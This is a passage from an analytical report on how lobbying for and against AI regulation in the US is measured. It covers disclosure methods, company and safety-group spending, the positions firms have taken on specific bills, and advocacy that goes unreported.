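The company reports $1.0 million under Method A and $1.3 million under Method C for the same lobbying. If it dropped its state campaign and advertisements, Method C would give $800,000, a lower figure than Method A would.

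The difference matters because much of the dispute over AI regulation has taken place in the states. Fortune wrote that its totals for technology companies "only account for federal lobbying". That is right for companies that use Method A, but a company that uses Method C would have included what it spent fighting an AI bill in California. A safety group that reports under one of the tax methods would also have included what it spent supporting the bill. Line 14 shows each filer's method, so an analyst can at least check whether two totals follow the same definition.

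### What companies and safety groups report

Meta has reported more lobbying spending than any other large technology company in recent quarters. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts its total at $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025. The total rose to $6.5 million and then $7.1 million in the next two quarters, before falling to $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026. Gold gives $5.9 million for the third quarter, so Meta's spending was about the same as a year earlier.

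The table compares the totals of six companies in two quarters, using figures from Axios and The Next Web.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million | +3% |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million | −1% |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.69 million | +35% |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million | −34% |
| Anthropic | about $1.0 million | $1.97 million | about +97% |
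| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.2 million | +30% |

The figures cover different times of year, and a single busy quarter can distort the changes. They still show that the industry's spending has grown unevenly. Anthropic's total roughly doubled while Nvidia's fell by a third. POGO's combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia doesn't show this difference.

AI safety groups report much less. In the first quarter of 2024, OpenAI spent $340,000, 1.8 times as much as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety combined. A year later, OpenAI's spending had risen to $560,000, while the Center for AI Policy's was still about $77,500. OpenAI's spending thus grew from 4.4 to 7.2 times that of the Center for AI Policy.

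A comparison should use the same quarter for both sides. OpenAI's $1.2 million from 2026 is more than six times the two groups' $187,501 from 2024, but part of that gap would come from two years of growth in AI lobbying. An up-to-date comparison would need each safety group's 2026 reports, along with reports from any firms that lobby for groups that don't file themselves. Groups below the registration threshold may have no reports.

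The largest companies outspend the Center for AI Policy on lobbying by so much that accounting details hardly affect the comparison. The Center reported $483,720 over nine filings, or about $54,000 a filing. Meta would exceed that average if 1 percent of its $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026 went to AI lobbying. For companies closer in size, the share that goes to AI can determine which one spent more on it.

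### How much of a total is for AI

A report that mentions AI gives only a range for AI spending. West Front's $60,000 filing for Microsoft listed AI with six other subjects in one entry and had two more entries, on antitrust and patents. AI spending could be anything from almost nothing to the full $60,000.

Analysts who want a single number sometimes divide the money equally, but they first have to decide what to divide it among.

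| Assumption | Amount assigned to AI |
|---|---|
| The whole filing counts as AI | $60,000 |
| Equal split among the three entries, with all of the first entry counted as AI | $20,000 |
| Equal split among nine subjects (seven in the first entry, plus antitrust and patents) | $6,667 |
| Equal split among the three entries, then among the first entry's seven subjects | $2,857 |

The largest estimate is 21 times the smallest, and the filing gives no basis for judging which is most accurate. An equal split also depends on how the filer groups subjects. If West Front had listed cloud computing and supply chain security as one subject, the estimate for AI would have gone up without any change in the work.

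The same problem affects company totals. In its coverage of the third quarter of 2025, Axios named eight subjects on which the five largest technology companies lobby: AI, content moderation, digital taxes and trade, privacy, online safety, Section 230, European technology policy and copyright. Dividing Meta's $5.99 million for the second quarter of 2026 equally among those eight would assign about $750,000 to AI, much less than Anthropic's total of $1.97 million. Counting all of Meta's lobbying as AI would make its figure about three times Anthropic's.

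It is more useful to calculate what share of Meta's lobbying spending would have to go to AI to match Anthropic's AI spending. Almost everything Anthropic lobbies on concerns AI in some way, so its total is a reasonable estimate of its AI spending. Meta spent more on AI than Anthropic if AI took up more than 33 percent of its lobbying spending. Someone who knows Meta's work in Washington could make an informed guess about whether it did, and readers could see how much the ranking depends on that guess.

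### Bloomberg Government's AI revenue

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the best-known dollar estimate of AI lobbying. It reports that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. That was 38 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $27 million in the fourth quarter of 2024.

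Bloomberg Government produced these figures by searching lobbying reports for its 33 AI keywords and adding up the income on the reports that matched. It left out reports that organisations filed on their own lobbying, which avoids counting outside fees twice but also omits the salaries of all in-house lobbyists. It counted the full amount on each matching report, although it acknowledges that some of the money may have paid for work unrelated to AI.

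Under this method, AI revenue would include all of West Front's $60,000 from Microsoft and all the disclosed income of Jeffries Strategies, a small firm whose clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber. In Bloomberg Government's analysis of the first three quarters of 2025, 100 percent of Jeffries Strategies' revenue came from clients "in AI or with AI policy issues", but the firm may also have worked on other issues for those clients.

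The estimate can rise even when no client pays more. Suppose a firm has ten clients that each pay $50,000 a quarter. If four of its reports mention AI in one quarter and all ten do a year later, its estimated AI revenue rises from $200,000 to $500,000 a quarter. Some firms may already be close to mentioning AI in every report. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government, "Every client has AI embedded now."

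The method overstates AI spending for some clients and understates it for others. For OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, it gives $330,000, the amount the company's four outside firms reported. OpenAI itself reported a total of $1.02 million, nearly all of which probably concerned AI, so the method misses about two-thirds of the company's AI lobbying.

Oprysko reports that Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 for lobbying that touched on AI in the same quarter, out of nearly $2.4 million in lobbying expenses. The $772,000 could overstate or understate Microsoft's spending on AI lobbying, depending on whether AI made up less or more than 32 percent of its total lobbying.

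Rankings by outside fees favour organisations that hire lobbying firms instead of employing their own lobbyists. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, which Bloomberg Government describes as "rivaling" Nvidia, but Nvidia reported $1.9 million in total lobbying expenses in the third quarter alone. Bloomberg Government also found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers, a music licensing group, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple did. Apple's lobbying expenses were $2.7 million in the last quarter of 2025, and most of that could have gone on its own staff.

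The money also covers lobbying on matters other than AI regulation. The second-largest client in the first quarter of 2026 was Coretsu, a startup that provides AI tools to the government. It paid five firms $610,000, more than Anthropic or OpenAI did. Oprysko notes that some of the companies hiring lobbyists for the first time want to sell to government agencies and have no particular interest in legislation. The filings do not show how much of Coretsu's money was spent on pursuing sales, but if most of it was, the company's high ranking is weak evidence of who is shaping AI policy.

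Bloomberg's figures for 2025 and 2026 are inconsistent. Oprysko reports that firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Yet Bloomberg had earlier described a smaller amount, $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, as a record.

The real mismatch is probably larger than the $2 million between those figures. Bloomberg Government's earlier work put spending in the first three quarters of 2025 at almost $92 million, an average of less than $31 million a quarter. AI lobbying was growing, so first-quarter spending was probably no higher than that average. If so, the newer method gives a figure at least 27 percent higher for that quarter.

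In-house lobbying does not explain the difference, because the company figures show that the newer analysis leaves it out. Oprysko gives OpenAI's outside fees, not its full expenses, and ranks Microsoft first with $772,000, although Microsoft's own report showed three times as much. Late and amended reports could have raised the older figure, but an increase of more than a quarter would be surprising so long after the deadline.

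A longer list of keywords could explain part of the gap. The older list did not include data centers, which had become a much bigger subject by 2026. But in Public Citizen's count for 2025, only about a tenth of the people qualified solely through broader terms such as "data centers". If money followed the same pattern, adding that term would raise the total by about 11 percent, less than half of the increase needed to close the gap. The rest is unexplained because Oprysko's article does not describe its method.

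The two series are closer in their growth rates than in their amounts. The older one grew by 38 percent in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, and the newer one by 36 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that income from reports that mention AI was growing by more than a third a year. But a chart that placed the $53 million directly after the $37.2 million would show a 42 percent jump in three months, and much of that could come from the change in method. Finding out how much would require searching both quarters' reports with the same list of keywords.

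## Which side a client is on, and whom it met

To compare lobbying for AI regulation with lobbying against it, analysts have to put each client on a side. The LD-2 has no line for a client's position, so they usually infer it from the type of client. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs for 2025 and assigned 5,016 of them, or 82 percent, to corporations and corporate trade groups. The other 18 percent belong to non-corporate clients such as unions, academic institutions and advocacy organisations. All of the 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists are corporate, as are 91 of the top 100.

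The split is good evidence of who pays for AI lobbying. It is a ratio of opponents to supporters only if companies oppose the rule and everyone else supports it. Suppose all the non-corporate pairs support a rule. If every corporate pair took a position, the two sides would be equal if 39 percent of the corporate pairs also supported the rule. If no company supported it and most had no view, the sides would be equal if 22 percent of the corporate pairs opposed it.

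### Reactions to one draft bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Frontier-model developers with revenues above $500 million would have to publish safety reports before releasing new models, report accidents to a federal centre, and undergo audits by licensed independent organisations. Each violation could cost them $1 million.

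The reactions did not divide neatly between corporate and non-corporate groups. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected that an "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, supported the audits but wanted states to keep the lead on regulation. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants rejected the whole bill with a "hard no".

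In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called the draft "a productive step forward" and supported independent audits. Anthropic (2026) published its own policy framework the same month the draft came out. The framework also calls for outside evaluation of models but opposes federal preemption of state law unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest.

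OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore closer to Steinhauser than to NetChoice on audits, and Anthropic was closer to Steinhauser than to OpenAI on preemption. Sorting clients by type would put OpenAI, Anthropic and NetChoice on the same side of both questions.

An analyst also can't tell which side an organisation is on just from knowing that it dislikes a bill, because critics can object for opposite reasons. NetChoice criticised the draft for asking too much of developers, while the two union presidents called it a "giveaway to the AI industry". An analyst who counted every critic of the draft as an opponent of regulation would wrongly put NetChoice and the union presidents on the same side.

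Public Citizen, which published the 82 percent figure, also took a side. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), its technology policy counsel, J.B. Branch, called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". NetChoice, at least, did not welcome the audits. Public Citizen's count may still be accurate, but its stake in the dispute is a reason to look closely at what the two categories contain.

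### Users of AI, universities and unions

Many of the clients in the corporate category mainly use AI and do not sell it. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of the 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists includes eight that fit this description fairly well:

- Edison Electric Institute, which represents power companies (38)
- Retail Industry Leaders Association (31)
- Medtronic, which makes medical devices (30)
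- Netflix (30)
- PhRMA, which represents drug companies (30)
- Comcast (29)
- American Hospital Association (28)
- Walmart (28)

Together they have 244 of the 1,233 pairs on the list, or about a fifth. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together have 211.

Users and developers can want opposite things from the same law. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system may want the developer to test it thoroughly and pay if it fails, but resist rules on how its own doctors use it. A bank could take the same view of software that scores loan applications. The audits in the Great American AI Act apply only to large developers of frontier models, so they would cost hospitals and banks nothing directly.

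Sorting clients by industry helps a little in telling which side they are on. Tanglis and O'Grady assign 382 pairs to 58 financial clients, a group that includes credit card issuers and cryptocurrency companies. But 42 of those pairs belong to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies and has more to lose from rules on developers than a card issuer does.

The non-corporate clients also have different aims. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity, signed a letter against the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). But the draft would also have the National Science Foundation support scholarships and fellowships for students taking AI degrees. A university could lobby for that provision without having a view on preemption, while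 a teachers' union could lobby to defeat the whole bill. Counting both as supporters of regulation would make that side look stronger than it is.

### Where AI companies disagree

Preemption divided AI companies well before the 2026 draft. OpenAI asked the federal government in March 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). When Congress considered a ten-year freeze on such laws later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it and proposed a national transparency standard (CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). By July 2026 OpenAI's Lehane still wanted a single national standard, but praised California, New York and Illinois for moving towards one by passing similar laws.

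*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, provided they had a public safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for some harms to children.

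In late May the Illinois House passed a third bill, SB 315, which requires annual safety audits by independent organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to a news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. An analyst who had put the two companies on opposite sides in April would have had to revise that about a month later.

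Trade associations opposed SB 315. NetChoice (2026) told a House committee that terms such as "meaningful human oversight" were too vague for companies or auditors to measure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the governor to veto the bill, also because of the audits (CCIA, 2026). A third association, TechNet, opposed the bill too, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, a fairly weak source. TechNet's *Member Announcements* show that OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined it. If the report is right and they were still members, they belonged to a group opposing a bill they publicly supported.

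Companies that sell AI chips can disagree with companies that buy them about chip exports. Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of these chips, supported it. Amodei has also argued for controls on chip exports.

A company can have two different aims when it lobbies on "export controls", and a filing that lists only that subject doesn't distinguish them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself. The controls took its models offline and started what Axios called "a scramble to negotiate". Anthropic's lobbyists could have asked that quarter for tighter controls on chips, looser controls on its own models, or both.

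Companies divide differently in other disputes. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Google and OpenAI soon added their names, although they sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). OpenAI has also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors. The bill's Senate sponsors say that, increasingly, the only opponents left are "Mark Zuckerberg and his lobbyists" (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*).

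| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Against, unless federal rules are strong | For a single national standard | Not clear | For, according to Shaw |
| Illinois SB 3444 (limits on liability) | Against | For | Not clear | Not clear |
| Illinois SB 315 (safety audits) | For | For | Did not immediately reply to a reporter | Not clear |
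| Kids Online Safety Act | Not clear | For | Against, according to the sponsors | Not clear |
| Open-weight letter | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed |

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) includes Nvidia among those lobbying Congress to preempt state rules. This description and the sponsors' remark about Meta are weaker evidence of each company's position than its own statement would be.

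### "All of the money"

In October 2026, Steinhauser contrasted public opinion with AI companies' spending on lobbying and political campaigns, telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO's article also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

Taken literally, the statement is false. Steinhauser's organisation files federal lobbying reports, including one that Steinhauser signed in January 2026 (Alliance for Secure AI Action, 2026). In September, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Ten days later, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) put donations by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political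 groups at over $180 million for the midterm elections. If that total includes all of Anthropic's $40 million, up to 22 percent of the money came from a company that publicly supports more regulation.

Anthropic also accounts for a large part of the combined lobbying total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in POGO's article. It spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the total implied by POGO's figures and about 45 percent of the lower total in the three companies' own reports.

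Anthropic lobbied in favour of regulation, but it also reported lobbying on Pentagon procurement, AI in health care and funding for an Energy Department research programme. It would therefore be wrong to count all of its lobbying spending as either support for regulation or opposition to it.

Steinhauser's point is more plausible as the weaker claim that most of the money, rather than all of it, is on one side. Most of the campaign money in Campaign Legal Center's total came from donors other than Anthropic, and safety groups report far less lobbying than the largest companies do. To establish the claim for any one rule, though, an analyst would need to know which donors and clients opposed that rule.

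Some critics doubt that Anthropic belongs on the side of regulation. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Anthropic's framework is some evidence against the simplest version of this theory, because it would exempt small rivals. It would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework could still burden large rivals more than Anthropic, which already does some of what the framework proposes. A company's motive doesn't change which side of a bill it is on, but it may affect which amendments the company asks for.

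### In defence of the corporate category

Splitting clients into corporate and non-corporate works well for some purposes. Companies that disagree about audits still share an interest in avoiding duties that cost them money, and most would like less exposure to lawsuits. When a company supports a rule, it will often prefer a version it can meet cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 after California and New York had required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill's audits were new, but much of the rest would have added little to what the companies already had to do.

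Campaign Legal Center makes a similar argument about a small group of AI companies, executives and investors, which it says has "a clear interest in determining how AI is regulated". It compares the group to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries. The argument can hold even if the companies disagree about some bills. If nearly all the well-funded participants are companies, lawmakers may spend their time choosing between the rules that different companies want, and hear less about options that none of them wants.

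Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies known for supporting AI safety rules, also make up very little of the total. Each had at most 28 of the 6,110 pairs, so moving both to the other side would lower the corporate share only from 82 percent to 81. The trade associations have more lobbyists, and at least two of them took the position on SB 315 that would be expected of corporate clients.

This is a fair defence of the category as a rough guide to bills that would impose costs on companies in general. It is much weaker for preemption or frontier safety rules, because thousands of the 5,016 pairs involve clients that may have no position on them. Finding out whether the hospitals, retailers, banks and power companies have a position, and what it is, matters more than correcting for Anthropic and OpenAI.

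### Assigning sides from public evidence

A better method is to choose one provision and look for evidence of each client's position on it, such as testimony, a letter to a governor, an endorsement in a sponsor's press release, or a published policy paper. The analyst records the date and the version of the bill, then classes the client as for, against, mixed or unknown. For the Great American AI Act, each client would have one classification for audits and another for preemption.

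A company's position should be recorded as unknown if the only evidence is a missing signature or an unanswered question. Anthropic's absence from the open-weight letter does not prove that it opposes open-weight models, and Meta's failure to answer a reporter promptly does not establish its position on SB 315. A trade association's position should be attributed only to the association, since its members may disagree.

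Clients with no known position can easily outnumber those whose positions are clear. Suppose that filings naming a preemption bill contain 100 lobbyist-client pairs, of which 40 belong to supporters, 15 to opponents and 45 to clients whose position is unknown. Supporters make up 73 percent of the pairs with known positions, but their true share of all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 85 percent. An analyst should publish that range along with the 73 percent, because clients that take no public position may differ from those that do.

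Private positions may also differ from public ones. A company can endorse a bill it expects to fail, or endorse it while asking for amendments that would weaken it. It can also leave the opposition to a trade association. Or a company can support a bill only in private. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials from Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that they supported the GAIN AI Act. Amazon had a reason to be discreet because it depends on Nvidia for chips, and a search of public statements would have missed its support.

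Leaks sometimes reveal part of what a company is asking for. In October 2026, Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic "found itself on the defensive". A few days later, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a Senate agreement on hold. Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI. That report would justify coding Anthropic as in dispute with the senators, but not as for or against regulation, because the company might have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

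### Records that state a position

Some states collect lobbying positions on bills, which the LD-2 does not. In Iowa, lobbyists declare whether each client is for, against or undecided on a bill. Colorado's reports show whether a lobbyist is supporting, opposing, monitoring or trying to amend a bill. Massachusetts requires lobbyists to report their position, if any, on each bill they work on.

*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) combines lobbying and hearing records from 17 states into a dataset with millions of positions on bills. Analysts can use such data to measure how often two organisations take the same side and group them accordingly. If hospitals usually sided with technology companies on AI bills, that would be evidence for putting both in one corporate category, but the category would be misleading if hospitals usually sided with patients' groups.

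A Massachusetts bill would require AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic has reportedly taken a different position on it from other large technology companies (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*), and an analyst could test this against the positions in the companies' state lobbying reports. In Illinois, people and organisations can file slips before a committee hearing as proponents or opponents of a bill, so the slips for SB 315 may show where some of the silent companies stood.

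Many state records are no more informative than federal ones. Virginia's entry for Steinhauser's group lists its lobbyist (Riki Parikh), a registration date in December 2025 and the subject (artificial intelligence), but no bill or position (VPAP's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action*).

Declared positions also have limits. A lobbyist who wants to remove the main provision of a bill can report that the client is neutral or seeking amendments. Each position is also tied to a bill number, and the bill's text may change several times under that number. Since the declarations are public, a company that hides its opposition from reporters has the same reason to hide it on the form, although a false declaration to a state regulator is riskier than silence.

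### Records that name the officials

The LD-2 lists the institutions a client's lobbyists contacted, but not the people. Shaw reported that about a dozen congressional aides, including staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, travelled to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Industry money paid for the trip. If the lobbyists reported those conversations on an LD-2, the form would show only "House of Representatives".

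In Canada's federal lobbying register, when a paid lobbyist has an arranged conversation with a minister, a member of Parliament, a senior civil servant or certain other officials, the client's registration must normally include a report by the middle of the next month. The report gives the date, the general subject, and the name and title of each of these officials who took part. An analyst can use the reports to count a company's meetings with one minister and compare the total with an advocacy group's, which is impossible with the LD-2.

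These reports covered AI legislation while Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025. A company that arranged a call with the industry minister to discuss the act had to name the minister and give the date. Comparing the dates of such calls with those of the government's amendments would show who had the opportunity to argue for a change, but not who asked for it, because the reports omit the client's position and what anyone said.

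The Canadian reports also leave out emails, letters and chance conversations, and lobbyists don't have to name most aides to ordinary members of Parliament. A Canadian version of the Austin trip could therefore leave few names on the register, even if the aides were drafting the bill.

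## Advocacy that leaves no federal filing

Even if the form required every client's position and every official's name, it would miss advocacy that nobody has to report. Unreported advocacy is work meant to influence policy that leaves no entry in federal lobbying filings. Of its four kinds, only failure to register is illegal.

| Kind | Why there is no filing | Other public records |
|---|---|---|
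| People below the legal test | They are unpaid, make at most one contact, or spend less than 20 percent of their time for the client on lobbying | Usually none |
| Exempt communications | The Act does not treat them as lobbying contacts | Hearing transcripts, published comments |
| Activities outside the Act | They do not involve contacting covered federal officials or preparing to | Election filings, state lobbying registers, nonprofit tax returns |
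| Failure to register | Someone who should file does not | None, unless the authorities act |

### Advisers below the threshold

For more than a decade after leaving the Senate, the former Democratic leader Tom Daschle advised clients at law and lobbying firms without registering as a lobbyist. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) notes that lobbying revenue at one of these firms, Alston & Bird, rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, after Daschle arrived. He may well have attracted that business, but the revenue does not show whether he spent enough of his time lobbying to meet the 20 percent test for registration.

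The law professor William Luneberg, quoted on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2013), said that "you can do a hell of a lot of lobbying" for a client at 19 percent of your time, just under the threshold. The threshold does not apply to advisers who leave all contact with officials to colleagues.

*Where Have All the Lobbyists Gone?*, published in The Nation around 2014, gives an early example from what is now the AI industry. Its reporter searched the lobbying register for several people and could not find most of them. One of those missing was Zach Wamp, a former congressman working for Palantir, which makes surveillance and defence software. Palantir's lawyer would not comment on what Wamp did there, so he may not have been required to register. By 2025 Palantir had 16 registered AI lobbyists, according to Tanglis and O'Grady, but that count would still omit anyone in a role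 like Wamp's.

Unpaid advocacy can also go unreported, which can benefit groups with little money. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, so a volunteer who visits ten congressional offices to ask for AI regulation does not count as one. According to the Clerk of the House, a firm does not have to register for a client it represents for free, because its income from that client stays below the threshold.

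### Costs without names

Some advocacy is only partly reported. A company's lobbying total includes the cost of its chief executive's lobbying, but the company does not have to name an executive who is not legally a lobbyist. It also does not have to list the White House on Line 17 if only that executive visited, because the line covers only contacts by the registrant's lobbyists.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced on its website that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump that month, and that the government had assured the company it would grant licences to sell its H20 chips in China. The public knows about the meeting because Nvidia and the press chose to mention it. If Huang and Trump discussed export policy, the meeting was a lobbying contact, and Nvidia had to report what it cost. For an executive with $1 million a year in pay and benefits, a four-hour visit costs about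 $1,900, which often wouldn't change the total Nvidia reports, because the company rounds it to the nearest $10,000.

The backers of a trade association can also stay unnamed. In one of the Clerk's examples, an organisation pays $30,000 a month towards an association's lobbying, sends it a list of legislative priorities and sometimes answers questions from the lobbyists. The association does not have to disclose the organisation as an affiliate, because the organisation does not plan or direct the lobbying. Under the same rule, an AI safety group does not have to disclose a philanthropist who funds its lobbying but leaves the decisions to its staff.

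### Counting the unregistered

*How much lobbying is there in Washington?* (LaPira, 2013) describes the main attempt to measure how many advocates are missing from the filings. The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas drew a random sample from Lobbyists.info, a commercial directory of people who work in Washington lobbying, and had student assistants look up each person's career online. They counted anyone whose paid private-sector job was to influence public policy as a policy advocate, whether or not that person met the legal definition of a lobbyist.

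According to LaPira's slides, also called *Shadow Lobbyists*, the directory had 31,967 entries in 2012, and the sample contained 367 of them. Removing federal employees and people who worked on elections left 285 advocates.

| Status in 2012 | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported lobbying | 136 | 47.7% | 11,850 |
| Registered at another time, inactive in 2012 | 52 | 18.2% | 4,531 |
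| Unregistered | 97 | 34.0% | 8,452 |

The last two rows add up to 52.3 percent, or roughly one unreported advocate for each reported one. The estimate of 11,850 reported lobbyists is close to the true figure of 12,389, which suggests that the sample represented registered lobbyists well, but this comparison does not test the estimates in the other two rows.

LaPira gives a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points, which is right for a sample of 367. But the 52.3 percent describes only 285 people, for whom the margin is about 5.8 points. The true share could be anywhere from about 46 to 58 percent, so the data support "about half" but not "more than half". The 52.3 percent also counts 52 inactive people, some of whom may have stopped trying to influence policy. Leaving out all 52 would lower the share to 42 percent.

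The directory could bias the estimate the other way. Its publisher takes some names from lobbying filings, so registered lobbyists are included almost automatically. Unregistered advocates appear only if their employer supplies their names or the publisher finds them, and those who avoid attention are the hardest to find.

LaPira also estimated that organisations spent $6.7 billion on federal advocacy in 2012, about twice the reported total. The estimate assumes that an unreported advocate accounts for as much spending as a reported one, nearly $270,000 a year. It probably counts some money twice, because a company's reported expenses already include the lobbying time of employees who are not legally lobbyists.

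If the 2012 ratio held for AI, the 3,570 people who reported lobbying on it in 2025 would have about 3,900 unreported counterparts. That figure is doubtful because the ratio is 14 years old, covers every policy area, and dates from a time when President Obama's restrictions on lobbyists gave people a reason to avoid registering. Those restrictions ended in 2017. The public count of AI lobbyists also includes anyone whose filing mentioned AI even once, and nobody has applied such a loose test to unregistered people.

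LaPira and Thomas found that former congressional staff were more likely to report their lobbying than former federal agency employees. LaPira's explanation is that people think of work on a bill as lobbying but not work on a regulation. Agencies decide many AI questions, including which chips companies may export, so the gap between actual and reported lobbying could be wider in parts of AI policy.

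Other estimates vary widely. James Thurber, a political scientist who has studied lobbying for more than 30 years, thinks that around 100,000 people work in lobbying and advocacy in Washington, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *What is shadow lobbying?* (2016). That is four times LaPira and Thomas's total, probably because he defines the group more broadly. The ratio of 3.8 unregistered lobbyists to every 100 registered ones is much lower than LaPira and Thomas's, but it covers only large lobbying firms. If both ratios are roughly right, most unregistered advocates work elsewhere, for example at companies, associations and consultancies.

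d'Este and colleagues looked for the effects of unregistered lobbying in the firms' own revenue. They tracked former members of Congress and senior staff who joined lobbying firms without registering, and found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when one arrived. Unregistered recruits with no background in Congress had no such effect, so the extra revenue did not come simply from having more staff. The gain was about the same as from a registered lobbyist of median skill. d'Este and colleagues conclude that either these people are exceptionally good or many of them exceed the 20 percent limit.

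The unregistered recruits could also be well connected. Clients pay for access, and a former committee chairman might bring in a large contract with a few phone calls, well below the limit that would require him to register. The study values the unregistered recruits' work at $149 million. The firms reported that money as lobbying income, so it appears in the filings, but the people who helped to earn it do not. This sort of unreported advocacy therefore distorts counts of lobbyists much more than spending totals.

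### Testimony, comments and compelled replies

The Act exempts several kinds of communication even when a registered lobbyist makes them. These include testimony to a congressional committee, written answers to an official's request for specific information, responses to a notice in the Federal Register, and anything that a subpoena, law or regulation compels.

Both sides use these routes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen testified on AI in financial services to a House committee in December 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI responded to a public request for comments on the government's AI plan by asking the federal government to override state AI laws. None of this has to appear in a filing, but the public record of it is better than an LD-2 because a transcript or published comment shows who wanted what, and on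 which date.

The exemptions have limits. The Clerk treats a required briefing as a lobbying contact if the contractor uses it to argue for a new contract or a change of policy. An employee who drafts testimony and also plans to use it as talking points for meetings with senators should count the hours spent on it towards the 20 percent threshold.

### Failure to register

Nobody routinely looks for people who break the law by not registering. GAO audits only filed reports, and notes that the law does not require it to identify organisations that failed to register. Enforcement starts with referrals about reports that registered organisations failed to file.

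As of 2023, d'Este and colleagues had found only one referral for illegal lobbying in the history of the Act, in 2014. The lobbying firm Carmen Group agreed to pay $125,000 for failing to report its work on emergency loans for a university after Hurricane Katrina. With so little searching for violations, the lack of further cases is almost no evidence of how often people break the rule, in AI or any other field.

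### Electricity markets

Tanglis and O'Grady point to a form of data center advocacy that does not appear in lobbying data. PJM Interconnection, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees, runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It develops its rules in meetings with power companies, customers and other interested parties. These rules can affect how soon a new data center gets power and who pays for the extra capacity.

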